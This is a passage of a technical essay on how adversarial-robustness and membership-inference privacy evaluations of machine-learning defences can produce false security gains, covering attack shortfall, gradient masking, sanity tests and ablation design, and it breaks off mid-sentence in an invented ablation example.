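# Ablation and reproducibility as evidence for security gains in machine learning

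## How an evaluation can create a security gain that is not there

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Machine-learning privacy concerns the risk that a trained model will reveal facts about the people whose records were used to train it. Researchers who propose a defence in either area usually attack both the defended model and a baseline (an undefended model or one with an older defence). They report the difference between the two scores as the security gain.

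Some reported security gains, called *evaluation artifacts*, come from the test rather than the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect. A year later, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and found it often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks work badly. Two ways to find out are ablation and reproduction. Ablation means removing or replacing one part of a method to see what it contributes. Reproduction means running the same code on the same data to see whether the result is the same. Both require some idea of how a false gain arises.

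### The attacker and the altered photograph

A claim that a defence works needs a *threat model*, a statement of the goals, knowledge and powers of the attacker the defence is meant to resist. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a robustness claim without it is either impossible or trivial to refute.

Take an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category, and suppose it sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories. The attacker's goal is any wrong label at all. The attacker's power is a *perturbation budget*, the largest change the threat model permits. Croce and colleagues, who run a public ranking of robust models, use a budget of 8/255 for these photographs: on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may move every colour value in the picture by up to 8. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to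 128. If the model correctly labels a photograph "cat", and some version of it within those limits gets the label "dog", that version is an *adversarial example*. In symbols, for a photograph $x$ with true label $y$ and a model $f$, it is an $x'$ with

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest change to any single value and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. A person would usually see the same cat in both pictures.

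A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a *black-box* attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. Most serious evaluations assume a white-box attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and the only secrets allowed are small, replaceable ones such as keys. White-box access is not enough for a good test, though, because someone can have every parameter of a model and still run a stock attack that ignores how the defence works. An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of a particular defence in order to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as of very limited use.

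The threat model also applies to critics. Someone who breaks a classifier by changing colour values by 20 has learned something about it but has not refuted a claim about changes of 8. No one expects real attackers to respect such limits. The argument for using them is that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

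*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and here one phrase covers two quantities. The quantity people care about is the true robust accuracy, the share of images on which the model is right for *every* permitted change:

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

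Here $B(x_i)$ is the set of all permitted versions of image $i$, and the bracket is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum over this set, an image counts as a failure if the model gets even one version wrong.

Nobody can check the whole set. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, and a budget of 8 allows about 17 whole-number settings for each value. That makes roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of one image. Some exact methods avoid checking every version individually, but they do not scale to models of useful size.

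So researchers run an attack, which is a search procedure, and count the images that survive. The commonest attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like this:

1. Start from the original photograph and compute, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss (a smooth measure of how wrong the model is).
2. Move every value one small step in the harmful direction.
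3. Pull back any value that has gone outside the budget.
4. Repeat, often hundreds or thousands of times.

The measured robust accuracy, $R_A(f)$, is the share of images that the model $f$ still classifies correctly under attack $A$. Nearly all published figures are measured this way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term "robust accuracy" to accuracy under one fixed form of PGD.

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can check that the altered image lies within the budget and gets the wrong label. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out, the attack itself cannot guarantee which. Missed examples can only raise the measured robustness, so it is an upper bound on the true value: $R_A(f) \ge R(f)$.

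A random sample of test images gives an estimate of ordinary accuracy that is as likely to be a little high as a little low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress that the error rate under a particular attack, by contrast, is biased below the true worst-case error rate. Testing on ten times as many images would shrink the random error but not this bias, which only a better search for inputs that fool the model can reduce.

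The number of attack steps needed to fool a network varies a lot from image to image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They needed a median of three PGD steps to fool it, but some images took thousands of steps before the network's label changed. An evaluation that stops after ten steps would record those images as robust.

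Certified methods can provide a lower bound on true robust accuracy. They prove, for a given image, that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and the share of images with such a proof is the lower bound. The proofs require a lot of computation and cover only the images tested, and the bound is often well below the true figure. For most defences, the published evidence gives only an upper bound.

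### What a reported gain consists of

We call the difference between measured and true robust accuracy the *attack shortfall*, $s_A(f) = R_A(f) - R(f)$, which is never negative. Uesato and colleagues define the same gap in terms of error and call it a model's "obscurity to an adversary." The gap is large when a model has many adversarial examples that the attack does not find.

Now let $D$ be the defended model and $B$ the baseline. Each measured score is a true score plus a shortfall, so subtracting one from the other gives

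$$\underbrace{R_A(D)-R_A(B)}_{\text{reported gain}} = \underbrace{R(D)-R(B)}_{\text{true gain}} + \underbrace{s_A(D)-s_A(B)}_{\text{difference in shortfall}}.$$

Some invented numbers show how bad this can get.

| Invented example | Measured robust accuracy | True robust accuracy | Attack shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| Defended model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
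| Difference | +10 points | −2 points | +12 points |

The defended model is slightly worse than the undefended one, but the attack works much less well on it, so a reader who sees 50% and 60% in the paper concludes that the defence helps.

A mediocre attack can still rank two models correctly if it falls equally short on both, because the shortfalls cancel. But there are good reasons to expect it to fall further short on the new defence, which exaggerates the gain. Carlini and colleagues note that people have tuned and tested existing attacks only against existing defences. Researchers have spent years attacking a well-known baseline, while a new defence has typically been attacked for some weeks by its own inventors. Choosing among designs adds to the bias. A team that tries twenty variants and keeps the one with the highest measured score is selecting for both true robustness and attack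 shortfall, and cannot tell from the score which it got.

Stronger attacks reveal the shortfall gradually. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a better attack lowers the defended model from 60% to 48%. The original attack's shortfall on that model was then at least 12 points. Comparing 48% with the baseline's 50% would not show that the defence is harmful, because the new attack has not yet been run on the baseline. If it lowers the baseline to its true 47%, the defended model appears one point better, although it is actually two points worse. A fair comparison needs comparable effort against both models, and even then the result is a difference between two upper bounds.

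### Where the shortfall comes from

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes the gap between ideal and measured robustness to three compromises that make the evaluation computable.

One gap concerns the permitted set of changes. Ideally a model would resist every change that leaves the picture looking the same to a person, but nobody can specify that set, so researchers use a numerical budget instead. The equation above doesn't include this gap because it takes the stated threat model as given. A defence could have no attack shortfall under a budget of 8/255 and still fail on a slightly rotated photograph.

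Another source of error is the loss. The attacker wants a wrong label, but "right or wrong" gives a search procedure no slope to follow, so attacks maximise a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label). A higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. Suppose the model gives one permitted version of the cat photograph 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% deer, and another 45% cat and 55% dog. Cross-entropy is higher for the first (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that maximises it chooses that version, which the model still labels "cat", and misses the second, which the model labels "dog". Xia and colleagues found failed attacks roughly like this, with the model's confidence spread over several wrong categories, and named them gradient traps. They think careful choice of the loss can remove this part of the error completely.

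The last compromise is the search method, which may stop far from the worst point. The extreme case is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples.

### Other ways to get a false gain

Attack shortfall is the most studied source of false gains but there are several more.

- **Weak baseline.** Almost anything looks good beside a badly trained model or a defence that others have already broken, which is why Carlini and colleagues want every earlier defence quoted at its accuracy under the strongest known attack.
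- **Favourable metric.** If ten attacks each fool the model on a different tenth of the images, a table listing them separately shows 10% error at worst, while an attacker who tries all ten fools the model every time; Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends taking the worst result image by image before averaging.
- **Choice of checkpoint on test data.** Training produces many saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, and whoever picks the copy that scores best on the test images is reporting the luckiest of many noisy readings.
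- **Chance.** With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, and training the same model again from a different random start moves the score further.
- **Bug.** An attack very often fails because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied it, and the result then looks exactly like a robust model.

With a weak baseline, unlike the other problems, the gain may be real, and a better attack would not remove it. But the comparison gives the false impression that the defence improves on the best existing methods.

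### Privacy: the same problem with a different attacker

The standard attack on privacy is *membership inference*, which tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a model was trained on the patients of one clinic, membership alone can reveal an illness. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A referee trains a model on a random set of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must then say whether the record was in the training set.

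In practice, an attack gives each record a score, and the attacker calls the record a member if its score is above some threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A defence can leave an attack's average accuracy near 50% and still leave a few people fully exposed. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% on each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, since 0.1% × 100% + 99.9% × 50% = 50.05% for A, yet B is practically useless while A exposes certain people completely. The better measure is the true positive rate at a low false positive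 rate, say 0.1%. With 10,000 non-members, an attacker at that setting wrongly identifies only ten as members, so its correct identifications are meaningful. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes this as the usual way to assess such attacks.

The asymmetry remains when the metric is leakage. A successful attack proves that a model leaks at least as much as the attack revealed, but a failed attack may only show that the attacker was weak. The equation for a reported gain still applies, with leakage in place of error.

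*Differential privacy* works from the other side. It is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure outputs, and it holds against every attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in a single record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

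$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta.$$

(This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the perturbation budget, which is written with the same letter.) The output here is the trained model. A small $\varepsilon$ means the procedure would produce any given model with nearly the same probability whether or not a particular person's record was in the data. The term $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and Abadi and colleagues want it below one divided by the number of records.

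This inequality directly limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models on which an attacker would answer "member" for some record. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. The true positive rate therefore cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.27% plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 2,981, so the limit is above 100% and rules out nothing at that false positive rate. Calling a model "differentially private" without giving $\varepsilon$ is therefore close to meaningless. The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists under *unit of privacy*.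 Protecting one photograph is a weaker guarantee than protecting everything a person contributed.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is *DP-SGD*. Ordinary training computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters) for each example in a small batch, averages the gradients and takes a step. DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single record can change the model much. It then adds random noise before taking the step. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that the noise is proportional to the clipping length so that it masks whatever one clipped example could contribute. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give the final $\varepsilon$. The guarantee applies to the algorithm as described, so if a programmer forgets to clip one of the gradients, the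 noise still reduces accuracy but the calculated $\varepsilon$ is wrong.

### What the different checks can rule out

Ablating a defence usually means switching off one component and attacking the model again. This compares two models, so the same equation applies, and measured robust accuracy can drop even if the component doesn't help. In the invented example, removing the one component that separates the defended model from the baseline would lower the measured score from 60% to 50%. The component's apparent contribution of 10 points would combine 12 points of attack shortfall with a real loss of 2. Carlini and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by removing every part that is supposed to provide security, keeping the incidental changes, and attacking the resulting model. If that model still looks robust, the attack is probably broken.

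The field has borrowed its terms for re-running and repeating studies from the US National Academies. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, use *reproducibility* to mean that an independent team gets consistent results from the same code and data, and *replicability* to mean consistent results on the same question with new data or different methods, such as a new implementation. They also warn that errors in the code carry through a reproduction, which matters a good deal for security claims. Anyone who re-ran the invented example, for instance, would get 50% and 60% every time.

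The word "artifact" has two meanings in this field. Security conferences use it for the code, data and trained models published with a paper, and they have committees for "artifact evaluation". An evaluation artifact is a false result created by the evaluation, and a paper can have both kinds. "Code release" is a clearer name for the published material.

| Kind of evidence | What it can rule out | What can survive it |
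| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of the attack | An attack too weak or too broken to find adversarial examples that are there | Shortfall that only a still better attack would reveal |
| Ablation | Credit given to the wrong component | A weak attack on every variant |
| Controlled comparison | A weak baseline or unequal training | Unequal attack shortfall |
| Attack by outsiders | Shortfall that the inventors' own attack left behind | Weaknesses the outsiders also missed |
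| Privacy audit | Code that leaks more than its stated $\varepsilon$ allows | Leakage too small for the audit to detect |
| Repeated measurement | A difference due to chance | Any bias common to all the runs |
| Survey of papers | The belief that a bad practice is rare | Doubt about any particular result |
| Re-run of published code | Figures that the code release does not produce | Bugs in the code, and a weak attack |

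## Tests of whether the attack itself worked

Evaluators can't directly measure how often an attack misses an adversarial example on a new defence, because they don't know the defence's true robust accuracy. But they can test the attack on cases where they already know the answer, such as an image known to have an adversarial example. If the attack fails there, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

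### Projected gradient descent and its settings

Researchers designed most of these tests with PGD in mind. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* gives its update rule as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x^0)}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^0$ is the original photograph, $x^t$ is the version after $t$ steps and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function replaces each rate with its sign (+1, −1 or 0), and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has exceeded the budget back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 3, a value that starts at 120 and keeps rising goes to 123, 126 and then 129, which the projection cuts to 128.

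The evaluator chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Each restart runs the attack from a new random point inside the budget, and only the most damaging run counts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget, and three restarts. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

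If the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the rule reduces to $x^{t+1}=x^t$ and the attack stays at its starting point no matter how many steps the evaluator runs.

### Gradient masking

A toy classifier takes pictures with a single pixel. It rounds the brightness $x$ to the nearest multiple of ten, written $q(x)$, and answers "dog" if the result is 130 or more and "cat" otherwise. A cat picture with brightness 122 rounds to 120 and gets the right label. Raising the brightness to 126 makes it round to 130, so the classifier answers "dog". This change of 4 is well within a budget of 8, so an adversarial example exists.

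Now suppose the attacker uses a loss $\ell(q)$ that rises smoothly with the rounded brightness. By the chain rule, the gradient at 122 is

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\ell'(q(x))\cdot q'(x)=\ell'(120)\cdot 0=0,$$

because $q$ is flat between 115 and 125. All of its change happens in the jump at 125, where it has no slope at all. PGD started at 122 never moves, and the evaluator records the picture as robust. This is gradient masking in its simplest form.

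Since $q(x)$ is always within 5 of $x$, the evaluator can fix this by treating the slope of $q$ as 1, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA computes the model's output with the real rounding and uses the substitute slope only for the gradient, which becomes $\ell'(120)$ and points upwards. With a step size of 2, PGD moves to 124 and then 126, where the real classifier outputs "dog". The substitute slope only guides the search, so a bad one can waste the attacker's time but cannot produce a false success.

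Rounding causes *shattered gradients*, which arise when part of the model has no usable slope or produces numerical errors. JPEG compression of the input has the same effect.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness. If a defence rotates and resizes each image at random before classifying it, the gradient from one draw may point the wrong way for the next. Evaluators then average over $m$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_m$ of the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT):

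$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

*Vanishing gradients* occur when a model's outputs are so extreme that the computed slope becomes zero. Classifiers turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 200, the probability of "dog" is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then also zero, although a small change to the picture might still reverse the order of the logits. Attacking the logits directly avoids the problem.

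In each case the evaluator follows the slope of a nearby, better-behaved function and checks the result on the real model.

Gradient masking can occur without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional networks they tested because numerical instability turned the gradients into zeros. Using a loss based on the difference between logits avoided the problem. They believe that all earlier examples of masking came from defences. If masking makes an attack fail on an undefended baseline, the baseline looks more robust than it is, and a useful defence can appear to add nothing.

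### Sanity tests

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists several quick tests. Most rely on the fact that an attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so if extra freedom reduces success, something is wrong with the attack.

An attack's success rate must not fall as the perturbation budget grows, because every picture within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. If the budget is unlimited, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a photograph of a dog, so the success rate must reach 100%. The attacks on the ballot classifiers failed this test, because some images kept their correct label even when Mahmood and colleagues allowed unbounded changes.

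An iterative attack must outperform a single-step attack, since it could start with the same large step and keep that result if later steps found nothing better. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate doesn't change. They expect white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that took a million.

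White-box attacks must beat black-box attacks, because an attacker who has the parameters can ignore them. The guide recommends making this comparison image by image, and there should be very few images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that fails this test. The defence passes each image through a compression model called Hyperprior before classification. It did well against attacks that computed gradients through the compression, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA.

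The comparison is reliable only if the black-box attack is strong, though. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs at random nearby points. PGD was stronger on every type of model except one, so the paper flags that type for gradient masking and clears the rest. But it gave SPSA only 16 samples per estimate, which makes for a weak attack, so PGD's better results are only weak evidence that the other models' gradients are sound.

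An attack that estimates slopes can fail for the same reason that PGD fails on the rounding function. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on recognising phishing links. XGBoost's output is constant over regions of inputs, so a small change to an input usually leaves the output unchanged. The paper scored models by accuracy under attack, averaged over a range of budgets. Under ZOO, which estimates slopes from such small changes, XGBoost scored 0.980, compared with an accuracy of 0.981 without an attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, it scored 0.362. Raising ZOO from 20 steps to 200 made no difference, so a test that doubled the steps would have wrongly indicated that the attack worked.

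A real attack must do better than random noise of the permitted size. If noise finds an adversarial example that the attack missed, the attack can be improved. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images. *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, compares an attack with noise of the same size. The attack reduced AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random generated image above a random real one) by 64.8–86.8%, and the noise reduced it by 9.8–15.9%. The attack therefore did more than degrade the pictures. Beating noise is easy, however, and is little evidence of how close the attack came to the worst case.

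### Why accuracy above guessing is impossible at a budget of 0.5

One limit on robust accuracy follows from arithmetic alone, and Carlini and colleagues use it as a check. Put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $g$ be the plain grey picture in which every value is 0.5. No value in any image $x$ is more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale, so

$$|x_j-0.5|\le 0.5\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad g\in B(x)\ \text{ whenever } \varepsilon=0.5.$$

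The same grey picture $g$ is therefore within the budget of every image in the test set. The model must give $g$ some label $c$, so $g$ is an adversarial example for every image whose true label is not $c$. Robust accuracy then cannot exceed the share of images labelled $c$. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of equal size, that share is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

Randomizing the model's predictions doesn't help the defender. If the model assigns the grey picture to category $k$ with probability $p_k$, its average accuracy on that picture across the ten categories is $\sum_k p_k/10 = 1/10$.

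Suppose a paper reports 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. Its attack then falls short by at least 30 points at that budget, a rare case where a reader can calculate the shortfall without running anything. That number does not apply to the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, but the same search produced both accuracy figures. The guide adds that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so accuracy that is still high at that budget is also suspect.

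### How much the settings matter

An earlier study by Rajhans and Khawarev also failed the many-steps test, because one-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD to a small neural network that classifies network traffic. They later reran PGD with five step sizes, always with ten steps and with budgets of up to 0.30 standard deviations per feature.

| Attack | Step size | Farthest that ten steps can go | Average accuracy under attack |
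| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | whole budget | – | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The third column, which is simple multiplication, seems to explain the result. PGD is a weaker attack than FGSM when its ten steps are too short to cross the largest budget, and a stronger one when they are long enough. Rajhans and Khawarev offer a different explanation, but it treats ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30 rather than 0.10. These are single runs on one dataset, but changing the step size moved the measured robustness of an unchanged model by about 10 points, which is as large as many gains that papers report for a defence.

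Restarts may matter less. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders by how far ten-step PGD reduced the model's margin, once with one restart and once with five. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.97. This is reassuring for comparisons among ordinary models, but much less so for a new defence, because a single model's rank could still change substantially. If one model in a list of 20 climbed five places and the five it passed each dropped one, the correlation would still be 0.977.

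Measured robustness also depends on the attack's budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* trained a classifier of clothing images to resist changes of up to 0.1. The classifier's robust accuracy was 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2. The paper also warns against inferring robustness from the loss curve during an attack, because two models with very different robustness had similar curves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two models score 72.98% and 75.26%. The large difference in accuracy appears only at 0.2.

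### Automatic warnings during an attack

Researchers often ignore checklists, partly because applying them takes judgement. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides automatic warnings for six common attack failures, each with a suggested fix.

Before the attack, their software checks whether the gradient is zero or impossible to compute. If so, the fix is to use BPDA. The software also tries 100 tiny random changes to the input. If these alter the loss by 10% or more on average, the gradients are too noisy to follow, and the fix is to use EoT.

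After the attack has run, a warning appears if the loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, in which case the attack needs more or larger steps. A second appears if the attack fooled a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model. A third appears if the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned its last point instead of its best one. Pintor and colleagues found this programming error in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks. The last warning comes from the unlimited-attack test in the 2019 guide, run on ten images.

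They tried the warnings on seven defences, most of which they chose because re-attack studies had already shown the original evaluations to be wrong.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | Vanishing gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients, last point returned | 67% | 9% |
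| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients, last point returned | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Too few steps, very small gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack left out the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Search unfinished or stuck | 75% | 3% |

Each figure comes from 100 images, but sampling error of about 5 points cannot explain drops of 32 to 94 points. Every original attack in the table triggered at least one warning. The attack on a well-known adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples) triggered none, and that model kept 48% accuracy under attack. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two warnings, so the defense's true accuracy under attack may be lower than the 9% measured.

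The choice of loss alone could decide whether an attack succeeded. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size left the distilled network with 99% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, and 0% when it used a loss computed from logits.

Pintor and colleagues then checked six more recent defences whose results nobody had overturned. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which goes a little far. These failures show that the search can get stuck on these models, but not whether the reported accuracy at 8/255 is too high, or by how much.

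### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test is to hide an adversarial example in the model and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Roland Zimmermann and three colleagues, does this while changing as little of the defence as possible. The procedure for each test image $x_c$ is as follows.

1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Call this part $f^*$.
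2. Draw random points well inside the budget around $x_c$, and other points exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer $g$ that answers 0 for $x_c$ and the inner points and 1 for the edge points. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new model $h=g\circ f^*$, starting from $x_c$.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, since $h(x_c)=0$ and $h$ outputs 1 at the edge. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. As a control, the evaluator tries about as many random points as the attack used. If random guessing succeeds almost as often, the test is too easy to show whether the attack works.

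Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two tests. In the regular test, the attacker has to find a planted example that the detector misses, and in the inverted test, one that it catches. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one of these tests but should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attack failed the test for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. The other two are the strongest evidence for the method, because the attacks failed the test before anyone broke the defences.

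The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence scored 0.04, missing 96% of the planted cases. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which had not frozen the running statistics that some of the network's layers use to rescale their values, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. With the statistics frozen and PGD raised from 20 steps to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

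The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one because it targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

All 13 defences turned out to be much weaker than their papers claimed, so the study cannot show how often the test would wrongly reject the evaluation of a sound defence. The test may sometimes be too strict, since four of the improved attacks failed it but still broke the defences they targeted.

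### Bad evaluations that pass

Two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack itself worked, but the code moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes on images it already got wrong. The planted test cannot reveal this error because the modified model always classifies the starting image correctly, so the two labels are the same. In the other, by Zhang and Wang, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

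A more general weakness of the sanity tests is that they mostly compare an attack with weaker ones. In the invented example, where the defended model's robust accuracy is measured at 60% but is really 45%, PGD could beat FGSM, noise and every black-box attack, improve steadily with the budget and reach 100% success without a limit. It could still miss the 15 points at 8/255 if the other attacks missed them too. Pintor and colleagues compare their warnings to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but never proves that none remain.

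Failing a test is not decisive either. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some worthless defences would satisfy all of them, and note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy every item.

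## Ablation experiments on defences

Most defences change several things about a model at once. A defence might train the network on adversarial examples, compress every picture before classification and add a new term to the loss. A good attack can show how robust the result is, but a single score for the whole defence does not show which change is responsible, so researchers run ablations. This matters to users of the defence because a useless part still takes computing time, often lowers clean accuracy and may make the model harder to test.

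### Removing parts, adding parts and testing combinations

Suppose a defence has a set $N$ of $k$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the robust accuracy of a model that has only the parts in the set $S$. One design removes a single part $i$ from the full defence and takes the drop in robust accuracy as that part's contribution:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Another design starts from the undefended model and adds a single part:

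$$v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing).$$

Removing a part from the finished defence shows whether the defence still needs it, while adding the part to an undefended model shows whether it does anything on its own. The two results can differ a lot because parts interact. To see the interactions, researchers have to test every combination, which takes $2^k$ models for a defence with $k$ parts. A defence with five parts needs 32 models, compared with six for removal or addition alone.

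Removing part of a defence can mean switching it off in the trained network or training a new network without it. If a network has only seen compressed images, switching off the compression gives it unfamiliar inputs, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Retraining avoids this problem but takes more compute, and each retrained variant needs its own tuning, which the next section covers. Retraining is the only way to remove a part that acts only during training, such as adversarial training.

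### Why each variant needs its own attack

A hypothetical defence combines adversarial training (A) with an input transformation (T), such as JPEG compression. One team attacks all four combinations of A and T, including the undefended model, with the same PGD code, written for ordinary networks. Another team adapts its attack to each combination. The two teams measure the following robust accuracies.

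| Invented example | Same attack on every variant | Attack adapted to each variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither part | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 48% | 46% |
| T only | 35% | 0% |
| A and T | 61% | 45% |

With the fixed attack, T looks useful in both designs. Adding it to the undefended model gains 35 points, and removing it from the full defence loses 13. A paper with these figures would report that both parts contribute and that they work best together.

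The adapted attacks reduce the robust accuracy of the model with only T to 0%, and removing T from the full defence raises robust accuracy from 45% to 46%. T's measured contribution has fallen from 13 points to −1, which is indistinguishable from zero on a test set of ordinary size.

The equation for a reported gain shows where the 13 points came from. If the adapted attacks find every adversarial example there is, the fixed attack falls short by 2 points on A alone and by 16 points on A and T together. T's apparent contribution is then

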